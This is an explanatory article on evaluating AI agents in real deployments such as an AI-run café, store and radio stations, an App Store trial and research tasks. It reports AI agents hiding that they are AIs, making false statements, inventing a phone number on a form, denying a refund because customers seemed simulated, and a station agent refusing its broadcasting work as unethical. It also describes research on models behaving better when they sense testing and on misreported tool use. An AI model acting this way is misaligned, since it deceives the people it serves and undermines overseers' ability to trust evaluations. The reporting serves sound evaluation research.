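If the early reports and the later figures count sales in the same way, the café made about half of Gemini's $9,000 in the first two weeks. Sales averaged over $2,300 a week in that period and less than $900 a week over the next five weeks or so. The opening weeks were busy because newspapers around the world were writing about the café. The sales figures don't show how much the agent was spending.

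### Gemini out, GPT-5.5 in

One reason for the change was that Gemini was easy to fool. A customer wrote, "I've been given a 99% discount — how do I apply it?" As far as Petersson's account shows, nobody had given the customer a discount, but Mona congratulated them and explained that a barista could change the price at the till.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over and has been much harder to manipulate, though Petersson thinks it sometimes goes too far. It refused an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Even a couple of extra customers might have covered the cost of a free coffee. But a café that agrees once can expect more such requests. The agent also had no evidence that the followers existed or lived in Stockholm, so a sensible manager might have asked to see the account before deciding.

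Petersson's chart shows the café's profits falling steeply under Gemini and rising a little under GPT-5.5, though the total remains well below zero. He warned that the two are hard to compare, mainly because Gemini had to deal with the launch publicity and GPT-5.5 didn't.

The publicity could have biased the comparison in either direction. It brought in customers who wanted to see the AI café, which raised Gemini's sales. It also made demand hard to predict, so an agent that ordered enough for the second week would have ordered too much for the fourth. It probably attracted more people who wanted to trick the agent, and it filled the inbox with odd proposals, including one to prepay for 300 coffees to give away.

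Gemini also had to find suppliers and pay for the initial stock, while GPT-5.5 took over a café with trained baristas and perhaps some leftover supplies. Andon Labs made the switch after unusually bad weeks, and a business will often recover somewhat from such a period under any manager.

The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that Gemini made mistakes that publicity doesn't excuse. It bought things the café plainly couldn't use and accepted a discount that a customer had made up. It is unknown how much of the later improvement was due to GPT-5.5.

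### The opening-hours error

Andon Labs once asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours. The agent analysed its sales records and concluded that the current hours were the best ones because it had no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times.

The mistake is easy to see if one writes down how a sale gets into the records:

recorded sales in an hour = demand in that hour × (1 if open, 0 if closed)

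When the café is closed, the right-hand side is zero whatever the demand, so the records would look the same whether the street was empty at six o'clock or thirty people were trying the door. The agent would also have approved any other schedule by this method. If the café had opened only between three and four in the morning and made one sale, the agent would have concluded that this was the ideal time to open.

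The one useful clue in the records was how much the café sold just after opening and just before closing. If a café that closes at four sells almost nothing after half past three, staying open later is unlikely to help, but if the last half-hour is one of the busiest, the café is probably turning people away.

To find out properly, the agent would have to open at other times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra hour costs 250 kronor in wages and each customer brings in 40 kronor after ingredients. To gain from the hour, the café needs seven customers who wouldn't otherwise have come, since someone who buys a coffee at half past four instead of half past three adds nothing. The agent should compare the takings of whole days with and without the extra hour, and continue for several weeks so that people have time to notice the new hours.

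The problem is simple, and a model like GPT-5.5 could very likely explain it if asked directly, but the agent didn't notice it in its own records. Coding may give little practice at noticing such problems. A programmer can test a program on a different input in seconds, while the café has to pay a barista to find out what happens at five o'clock. In a business, an agent's earlier choices determine which data it has, and it must sometimes spend money to get the data it lacks.

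The episode is limited evidence because it is one answer to one question, and the question invited the agent to defend the schedule. The agent might have proposed a trial if it had been asked to improve the hours.

### Four radio stations

Andon FM has four stations, each run by a different company's model. When Radio Online published *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities*, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Each agent started with $20 and was asked to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. The agents bought music, planned programmes, sold advertising and talked to listeners.

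The stations ran for about five months before they attracted any publicity, according to Business Insider, quoted in The SWLing Post (2026). Barrett Media (2026) puts their combined revenue at a few hundred dollars over roughly six months, with only one real sponsorship, a $45 deal that Gemini's station found. Claude spent its money on protest songs and tried to resign on air on the grounds that broadcasting around the clock was unethical.

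Andon Labs tracked each station's share of listeners after the public launch on 14 May. Gemini's station briefly had nearly 70% in early June, around the time it played a Nazi marching song that a listener had requested, but by 22 June Claude's had about 60%. Petersson wasn't sure why. He suggested that Claude might have better taste in music or interact more with its listeners, and noted that it was good at using Twitter.

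Later totals come from Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote his article with help from ChatGPT, so they need some caution. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Station's model | Listening hours since 14 May | Revenue | Revenue per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | $23.77 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | $20.08 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | $13.63 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | $21.04 |

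On these figures, Claude's station had about 41% of all listening, a smaller lead than its late-June share suggested. Revenue mostly followed audience size, although GPT's station earned noticeably less per hour than the others. The four stations together made about $5,700 in three months, many times what they had made in the previous six, so publicity probably mattered more than anything the agents learned.

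Shimabukuro calls the stations a rare "apples-to-apples comparison". They are more comparable than the café's two managers, since all four stations had the same budget and ran over the same months. But each model ran only one station. Listeners bring other listeners, so a single popular post could give a station a lead that has little to do with how well its model generally runs a station.

### Money spent on arrival

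Petersson was more interested in what Claude's station did with its income. The agent accepted a company's offer of $250 for an advertising slot, then spent the money almost at once on things like new songs. On his chart of daily income and expenses, days of high spending closely follow days of high income. He concluded that the agents are bad at long-term investment.

The chart alone doesn't establish this. A station with a tiny music library may be right to buy songs as soon as it can, because they attract listeners. As these accounts describe it, the station also has no rent or wages to pay, so it has less reason than a shop to keep a reserve.

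It would count against the agent if it bought songs without checking whether earlier purchases had brought in listeners, or if it never considered saving for something larger, such as a promotion costing several weeks' income. Petersson says he has seen no clever long-term thinking of this kind. The agent's reasoning logs would be better evidence than the timing of its payments, because they could show whether it weighed the alternatives or simply spent whatever was in the account.

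### The people who work for the agents

Luna and Mona choose staff and give them instructions, but Andon Labs legally employs the workers at the San Francisco store, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company says that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though Fortune (2026) notes that its statement ends with "For now."

The guarantee protects workers from the agent's mistakes, but working for an agent can still be unpleasant. Carson described Luna as lenient but called its role "nauseating", and said he stayed because he needed the work. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Luna's monitoring of employees and its false statements about its own actions among the harms.

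One barista in Stockholm first thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April. He got the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona, and the salary is good, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. But Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Swedish employers are not supposed to do. An agent has no working hours of its own, so a limit on when it may send messages would have to come from its instructions or the harness.

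The OECD's AI incident database also has an entry on the café, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), but the entry contradicts itself. According to its summary, which is marked as AI-generated, no direct harm has occurred, yet the explanation below it refers to violations of labour rights.

Applicants to the store had less protection than employees. In phone interviews, Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI, sometimes by choice. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Mediafax reports that the two people it hired knew from the start that their boss would be an AI. Both accounts can be right if Luna told some candidates and not others.

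Luna kept quiet about being an AI because the information might put some applicants off, but that is also why it mattered to their decision. Mona also hid that it was an AI to get a better result when dealing with the alcohol licence. The two agents ran on models from different companies. Both had been told to make a profit, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told them to hide that they were AIs.

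It is less clear who is responsible for harm to customers. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if someone got food poisoning at the café. Presumably Andon Labs would be, because it signed the lease, but no such case has tested this.

### Whether the store is mainly publicity

Some people doubt that the store is an experiment at all. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that it has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admits that his article adds to the publicity. Andon Market's website promotes the store by listing its coverage in the New York Times, USA Today and NBC News, and calls it San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique, although Andon Labs signed the lease.

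Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund told Observer that AI is measured too little and that running the store helps the company improve its benchmarks. The founders also believe that businesses like this are coming anyway, and would rather be the first to run one while recording everything the agent does. They say they do not want to run a chain of AI shops. An Andon Labs employee said the company wanted to use the café to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes common.

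These aims are compatible with wanting attention, and Andon Labs has published figures that a pure advertisement would leave out, such as model fees nearly equal to the store's revenue. That doesn't entirely answer the charge, because failures attract attention too. Newspapers are more likely to report that an AI ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove than that it ordered the right amount of milk. Outsiders mostly see the episodes that Andon Labs or a journalist chose to describe, and can't tell how many ordinary decisions went well. Backlund himself complained that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are.

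For an evaluator, the more serious problem is that publicity distorts the results. Some of the store's 512 sales were to people who came to see an AI shop and bought a souvenir, and those sales are weak evidence of how well Luna chose its stock or set its prices. Backlund hopes to keep Luna running for the whole three-year lease and to try new models as they appear. As the curiosity wears off, the store will probably sell less, and its sales will become better evidence of how well the agent runs a shop.

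## Testing on a single real project

Andon Labs has one shop in San Francisco and one café in Stockholm, and it can't repeat either project fifty times and average the results. Other evaluators face the same problem when a task is long, expensive and tied to a particular time and place. Kapoor and colleagues think such trials can still provide good evidence, and they have tried to turn a loose collection of demonstrations into a method.

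### Five dimensions

The boundary between open-world evaluations and benchmarks is blurry, so Kapoor and colleagues describe five dimensions and classify a test by its overall pattern:

- openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, or works in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment)
- complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other
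- number of tasks: whether there are few enough to inspect each one closely
- human intervention: whether people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test
- method of evaluation: whether the evaluators rely mainly on reading logs or on a single score

Here is how three of the tests described so far compare:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
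|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Prepared copy of the code | Simulated suppliers and customers | Real customers and money |
| Duration | One bug fix | One simulated year | Weeks or months |
| Number of tasks | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Human intervention | None | None | Staff check purchases and sort out trouble |
| Method | Hidden tests | Bank balance, with some reading of logs | Mostly logs and accounts |

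Vending-Bench 2 is as long as an open-world evaluation but is scored like a benchmark. The store and the café are less like a benchmark than Project Vend is, because their agents also deal with employees, rented premises and public authorities.

A real setting is neither necessary nor sufficient for a project to count as this kind of evaluation. Anthropic used its models to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser, but mainly to get the flaws fixed, so Kapoor and colleagues count that as a deployment. They do count a livestream in which Claude played a Pokémon game and was stuck in one place for about 80 hours. The game is a closed world, but people followed one long task in detail. They treat a deployment as an evaluation only if someone documents the agent's role systematically and in public. The store in San Francisco is a borderline case by that standard, because much of what outsiders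 know about it comes from selected episodes.

### An app for the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run these evaluations regularly. The first was the attempt to get a simple iPhone app into Apple's App Store.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can use a web browser and run for days. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees. The team also ran two rehearsals, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

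The team told the agent that it was being tested and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. They expected a capable model to guess that it was being tested anyway, and they argue that this knowledge matters little in a test of ability, because it isn't enough to get an app published.

The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple for review. It prepared the certificate that identifies the developer to Apple, put a privacy policy on a public web page and filled in the compliance forms. Apple approved the app ten days later without substantive objections, and a person then released it, as Apple's rules require.

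People had to step in five times. Four of these were because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. Apple's software, for example, blocks simulated mouse clicks on the dialogs that confirm a login. The fifth was avoidable. While waiting for Apple, the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier and asked for help. When a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and continued with that. Luna similarly lost track of its own employee handbook.

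The run cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Much of this cost came from the team's decision to set the harness to wake the agent every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every thirty. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

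Apple's form also asked for a phone number. The agent had none, and instead of asking for one, it made up a number from a range reserved for fiction. The team discovered this only afterwards, in the logs. They suspect their instructions encouraged it, because they had told the agent they would count its requests for help.

Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's security team about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, because anyone who repeats the setup could flood the store with apps. The eight hours of preparation are needed only once, so they would hardly slow down a spammer.

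A coding benchmark would have ended once the code passed its tests, within the first 45 minutes and $25. The agent made its most informative mistakes later, while dealing with someone else's paperwork and waiting for an answer. A bug-fixing test can't show what an agent does when a form asks for a phone number it doesn't have. Passing tests is a limited standard even for code. Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject many of the agent-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

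Apple raised no objections to the app, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a reviewer who rejected it and wanted changes.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task with much less guidance than the App Store, which has fixed rules and forms whose requirements an agent can find out. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper good enough for the same conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

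This design keeps the agent from looking up the answer, which isn't on the web or in the training data. It also uses graders who have spent months on the question, unlike many conference reviewers. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were rerun. A developer who sends AI-written papers to a conference can also submit dozens and announce only the one that got in.

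One question was whether researchers can treat a language model's personality traits as positions in a space and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a change in the data makes the predictions materially less accurate, but not when the change is harmless.

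Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional credit for GPUs, and web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 ("Reject") and the alarm paper 1 ("Strong Reject") on a six-point scale. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work. GPT-5.5 drew a similarly unsupported conclusion when it defended the café's opening hours.

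The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team had surveyed twelve collaborators before seeing any results. Eleven answered a question about errors, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The group's median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

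### Why the papers failed

The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and identified five failure modes, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The first problem was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The original authors found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned them when the tests failed. The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five.

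The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. (The AI reviewer may not be a good judge, however. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.)

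Third, the agents didn't start over. The agent designing the alarm rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining 110 or so on a paper arguing that the models' internals offer no advantage.

Fourth, the agents managed their resources badly. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-fee budget unspent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

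Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used a $60 credit for the best reviewing tool it had.

A faulty harness could have caused some of this. A bug in OpenClaw forced the team to reset one agent's session fourteen times and the other's five times, and each reset erased part of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The new agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no original contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find and use a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

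The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw was to blame, though it was a single run on one of the two questions. The grading is also open to doubt because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and are coauthors of the study. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. The study also has no human baseline. The original authors worked for months, and a good researcher given six days might have had their paper rejected too.

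Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection about time by pointing out that the agents didn't use all the time they had. They add that the reviewers criticized poor choices of data and experiments, which extra days wouldn't have fixed. This is a fairly convincing explanation of these two papers, but it supports a narrower claim than the title suggests, because a short research project with a modest aim might have gone better.

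The two CRUX experiments suggest that coding skill carries over well to the technical and administrative work around a project, but less well to deciding what is worth doing and when to abandon it. The app agent always had a next form to fill in, while the research agents had to choose their next step without knowing whether any approach would lead to an answer.

### AI Village

A business or a paper has a recognizable measure of success. AI Village, run by a charity, gives a group of agents looser goals, such as organizing an event or raising money, and usually changes the goal every week. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the project has run every weekday since 1 April 2025 and has grown from four agents to more than fifteen. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, an e-mail account and a place in a group chat. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts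 the agent to write down what it will need later, and the agent then starts afresh with those notes. One agent forgot that it had a Twitter account and never posted from it again.

The organizers send the agents an opening message and perhaps one to four more during the week. The agents need permission to contact strangers because they have often overestimated how useful their messages would be to recipients.

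In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. A year later, newer models with the same aim and a similar number of hours raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) doesn't think the models had become worse at fundraising. The newer models made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But in 2025 the public could join the chat, and viewers there helped the agents and were the main donors. By 2026 the organizers had closed the chat to people, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

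The agents also aimed much of their publicity at other AIs. On a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. This was a failure of judgement, and the loss of the human audience doesn't excuse it, but we can't tell from the fundraising totals how much this hurt the fundraising. Nor can we tell how well any one model did, since the agents shared the work, influenced each other, and raised the $2,000 together with a crowd of friendly people.

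### The best run and the usual run

Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to know the best an agent can do with a generous budget and some help, while benchmarks usually measure how often an agent succeeds under fixed conditions. A single success shows that a task is possible, but measuring the agent's reliability requires repeated attempts.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

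1 − (1 − 0.10)^k

which is about 65% for ten attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times and reports the best result will probably have a success to show, although the agent fails nine times out of ten.

Which measure matters depends on who is using the evaluation. If each attempt at an app costs $25 to build and submit, a spammer with that 10% success rate pays about $250 for each published app and may find that acceptable. Apple therefore needs to know what is possible so it can prepare before such agents become common. A café owner has only one café, so an agent that runs it well once in ten attempts is useless to them. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the number of attempts, or the success rate for a given budget, alongside the best result where possible.

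A failure is weaker evidence than a success about the best an agent can do. The published app shows that Opus 4.6 could publish an app, but Opus 4.8 might have written a better paper than the two that were rejected if it had used a different harness or had a luckier start. Kirgis and colleagues therefore had more reason to repeat their experiment than the app team did.

### When people may help

When a test measures the best an agent can do, people may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, a person may solve a CAPTCHA for an agent in a test of whether it can publish an app, but the same help would invalidate a test of whether websites can keep agents out.

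Sometimes overcoming an obstacle is part of the ability being tested. Handling a ten-day project includes keeping track of login details, so Kapoor and colleagues were right to count forgetting them against the agent. The leading question that prompted Luna to recommend a dismissal helped it make a judgement that a shop manager should make unaided.

Kirgis and colleagues gave some help of this kind. They repaired the harness, extended the deadline by a day after the agents had reported what they would do with more time, and asked for a more readable rewrite. Clear writing is part of research, so they would have deserved some of the credit if the rewrite had led to an acceptance. The papers' failure is more convincing because it happened despite this help.

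### The six recommendations in order

Almost every published open-world evaluation that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed left out something a reader needs, such as the ability under test, the help that people gave, the logs or the cost. Their six recommendations are meant to prevent this. An evaluator could follow them in this order:

1. Write down which ability the trial measures and what a success would prove. The C compiler that Claude agents built impressed people who were judging whether agents could finish such a project, and disappointed those who were judging it as a compiler.
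2. Rehearse with the real harness and accounts, and stop before anything affects outsiders. Faults in the setup then show up before they can spoil the main run.
3. Have a second agent watch the first one during the run and flag anything odd. It might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. In AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited e-mails.
4. Let people help with incidental obstacles, and record when they did so, why and how. This includes doubtful cases, such as whether a crash was the agent's fault.
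5. Read the logs closely and publish them, so that others can check the conclusions and look for things the team missed. A trial with real customers or employees would first need to protect their privacy.
6. Report the cost along with the result, preferably by stage. The figure of $1,000 for an app is misleading unless readers know that $975 of it went on waiting.

Kirgis and colleagues usefully recorded their collaborators' predictions before sharing any results. Without that record, it would be easy to claim afterwards that everyone had expected the engineering to succeed and the research to fail. They would also like future core teams to include people who disagree with them, because someone who expects agents to lack creativity may find a lack of creativity in the logs.

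### Objections and replies

One app and two research papers are a tiny sample. Kapoor and colleagues answer that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, and that money spent on hundreds of short tasks can't also pay for one that lasts weeks. This answer works for the app, where the claim is that an agent can do something, but less well for the research study, where the claim is about what agents can't do. Kirgis and colleagues accordingly call their evidence early and plan to test more papers and newer models.

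Critics can also object that these trials follow no common standard and can't be reproduced exactly. Kapoor and colleagues accept this for the sake of realism, since the standardization that makes benchmarks easy to repeat also keeps them from matching real conditions. Published logs let other people check the analysis, but not whether a second run would have gone the same way. The logs of a long task can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so a reader may miss something important.

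They fully concede that these evaluations can't reliably rank models, because two runs by the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They recommend using them to find out what an agent can do, not to decide which agent is better. For example, the café changed from Gemini to GPT-5.5, but one trial of each can't show which is better.

The internet also changes between trials. An agent that repeats a task next year may find a description of how the first one did it, and may succeed because of that. Kapoor and colleagues reply that benchmarks with internet access have the same problem, and that those without it are less realistic. But publishing logs, as they advise, makes the problem worse. They released the full logs of the app experiment, so a later agent given the same task could read how the first one got through Apple's forms.

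Unpublished research questions avoid this problem, but only until the research is published. The personality paper is now public, so a fair test of the next model will need another unpublished paper and authors willing to grade the result.

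## Turning a real deployment into a repeatable test

On 6 June 2026, the agent running Gemini's station on Andon FM apologized on air, in German, for playing "Erika". A listener had requested the song, and others had then told the agent that "Erika" was a marching song of the Wehrmacht, the armed forces of Nazi Germany.

A single broadcast can't show how often an agent would make this mistake, or whether other models would make it too, and as Petersson says, Andon Labs can't run a million radio stations to find out. An evaluator could send the same request to a simulated station as many times as they like, but the agent might realize that the listeners aren't real.

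### When the agent knows

Simulation awareness is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that it is in a simulation or a test. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected this in Vending-Bench. When a customer wanted a refund for a defective item, Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, reasoned that it could skip the payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

The model's excuse for refusing the refund was that nobody would be hurt, which was true. Refusing a real person the refund would be misconduct, but the excuse wouldn't apply then, so we can't tell from the log how the model would treat a real person.

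A model can also behave better if it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic tested this on an early version of Opus 4.8 by altering the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. To find a pattern for being tested, the researchers took the difference between the activations for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and those for a similar sentence about an ordinary conversation. They derived two more such patterns, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. Then they suppressed each pattern while the model worked through 200 simulated scenarios.

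The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its behaviour became moderately worse. It more often cooperated with misuse, left out important facts and deceived people without being prompted to. In the scenarios with the largest changes, the model often identified a problem while reasoning and then ignored it in its answer.

This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat better than it is, but the size of the effect is uncertain. As a control, the researchers suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. That also made the behaviour worse, though by less. Suppressing any of the patterns damaged the model's output in general, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from that damage.

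Awareness of being tested gave Fable 5 an excuse to behave worse and seems to have made Opus 4.8 behave better. Evaluators therefore can't correct for it by adjusting scores by a fixed amount.

### What the agent doesn't write down

The easiest way to check whether a model detected the test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But the reasoning doesn't record everything that leads a model to act, so finding no remarks doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the test.

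Anthropic has preliminary evidence of such a gap. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, took the activations at fifty random points in each, and used an experimental tool to translate them into short descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated that the model was taking a grader into account, although the prompt hadn't mentioned one and the model never wrote about one. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the tool to give precise rates. A grader also isn't the same as a simulated customer, but a model that can take one into account without writing about it can presumably do the same with a simulation.

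Asking the agent directly is only slightly better. During his talk, Petersson asked a simulated copy of the San Francisco store's agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running "a very real store". He took this as a good sign because, in his experience, models that suspect a simulation say so when asked. But an agent could also give this answer because a store manager would. Being asked also gives the agent a reason to suspect a test.

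### How a fork works

The copy that Petersson questioned was an environment fork, a copy of a real deployment, with the agent's history, from which events continue in simulation. Andon Labs developed the method to combine the realism of a deployment with the repeatability of a simulation. It works like this:

1. The agent runs the real business and builds up a history of messages, decisions and notes.
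2. The evaluator chooses a moment, such as the arrival of a listener's request, and copies the agent's surroundings as they were then.
3. The agent continues from that moment in the copy, where its actions don't affect real customers.
4. The evaluator returns to the same moment and runs it again, with the same model or a different one.

A forked agent remembers things that really happened, whereas an agent running an invented business has an invented past, and a capable model may find gaps in it. Petersson says forking "dramatically decreases simulation awareness", and that during the first few turns a model can't possibly know that it is in a simulation. He gave no measurements, but the claim is plausible for a replayed event. A real listener wrote the song request, so the model may not see anything invented until after it has decided what to do.

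### The song, 25 times per model

Andon Labs returned to the moment of the request and gave each of four models 25 attempts:

| Model | Trials in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

In some of the Gemini trials, the model reasoned that the song had historical baggage and that it needed to be very careful, but it played the song anyway. A quiz about the song's history would have missed this failure because the model could have answered correctly.

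Two models refused every time, but that doesn't mean they would always refuse. Suppose a model plays the song with probability *p* each time. The chance of 25 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^25. The usual upper limit, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the rate at which such a streak would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

So the true rate could be as high as about 11%. At that rate, a station that received ten such requests would have about a 70% chance of playing the song at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, a model would have to refuse about 300 times in a row. Running that many trials would be easy enough with a fork but impractical with real stations.

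The differences between the models are much clearer than the exact rates. A model that played the song half the time would refuse 25 times in a row in only about one of every 33 million sets of 25 attempts.

The replay may not have tested the model that made the original mistake. Radio Online listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the station's model, while the replay used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Petersson's slide about the broadcast identifies the model only as "Gemini". If the station was still running on 3.1 Pro in June, the replay doesn't show how often that model would repeat the mistake.

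### The same idea with a million conversations

Before releasing a new chatbot, OpenAI uses a closely related method to predict how it will behave. The company replays previous conversations with the new model, as *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. The technical paper is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

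The test uses random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed. The new model writes the next reply to each message, with the earlier conversation as context. Automated graders then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as lying about using a tool, and the resulting rates serve as forecasts. Once the model is public, running the same graders on real conversations shows whether the forecasts were right. The published song experiment doesn't include this kind of check.

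Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

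Williams and colleagues measured awareness by giving complete logs to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and nearly 100% of those from traditional tests such as SWE-bench. This check works even if the model being tested never mentions a test.

The close match between 5.4% and 5.1% is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.2 had also written the replies in both sets and real users had written the messages, which left few differences to detect. The result mainly confirms that OpenAI's replay setup doesn't add obvious signs that a chat is a replay. Simulating a store or a radio station would mean reproducing much more than a chat.

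### Taking over another model's history

All four models in the song experiment took over a station that Gemini had been running. This is fine for testing what would happen if Andon Labs changed the model, as it did at the café, but less suitable for finding out how Claude would behave at a station of its own. Claude's own station had spent its money on protest songs, so a Claude agent might have built up a different audience and received different requests.

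OpenAI has measured this kind of error. It had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, as well as its own. The difference between the two sets of results shows the effect of inheriting another model's history. OpenAI then compared the replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real behaviour, which shows the effect of flaws in the simulation. Those flaws caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

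This is encouraging for forks, but the evidence may not fully apply to the radio stations. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, while the four radio models come from four companies. The user also writes much of the history in a chat, while a radio agent has chosen most of the songs and written its own notes.

Andon Labs could check how much a station's history matters by forking all four stations and inserting the same request into each. Running each of the four models 25 times at every station would take 400 trials. If Opus 4.8 still refused at Grok's station and Grok still accepted at Claude's, the history would matter little.

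### How long the realism lasts

A fork starts with a real history, but the simulation has to supply everything that happens afterwards. This matters little for the song, because the model decides almost at once, but it would matter a lot for the café's opening hours. If a forked café stayed open until six, the evaluator would have to invent the customers who came in after four, and the result would depend on those invented customers.

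Anthropic has some evidence that short continuations are convincing. It added a few simulated turns to real coding sessions from its own staff, then asked Opus 4.8 at the end of each session how likely it was to be a test. The model easily recognized completely simulated sessions but had more trouble telling the extended sessions from 89 fully real ones. Anthropic warns that the long real part may have outweighed the few simulated turns. A longer continuation would give the model more simulated text to detect.

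Real materials can also help when the simulation is longer. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, using Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and the computer system while the target model does the work. They showed a language model judge one simulated log and one real log and asked it which was the test. Their measure of realism, the "realism win rate", is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong, so 50% means the judge does no better than chance.

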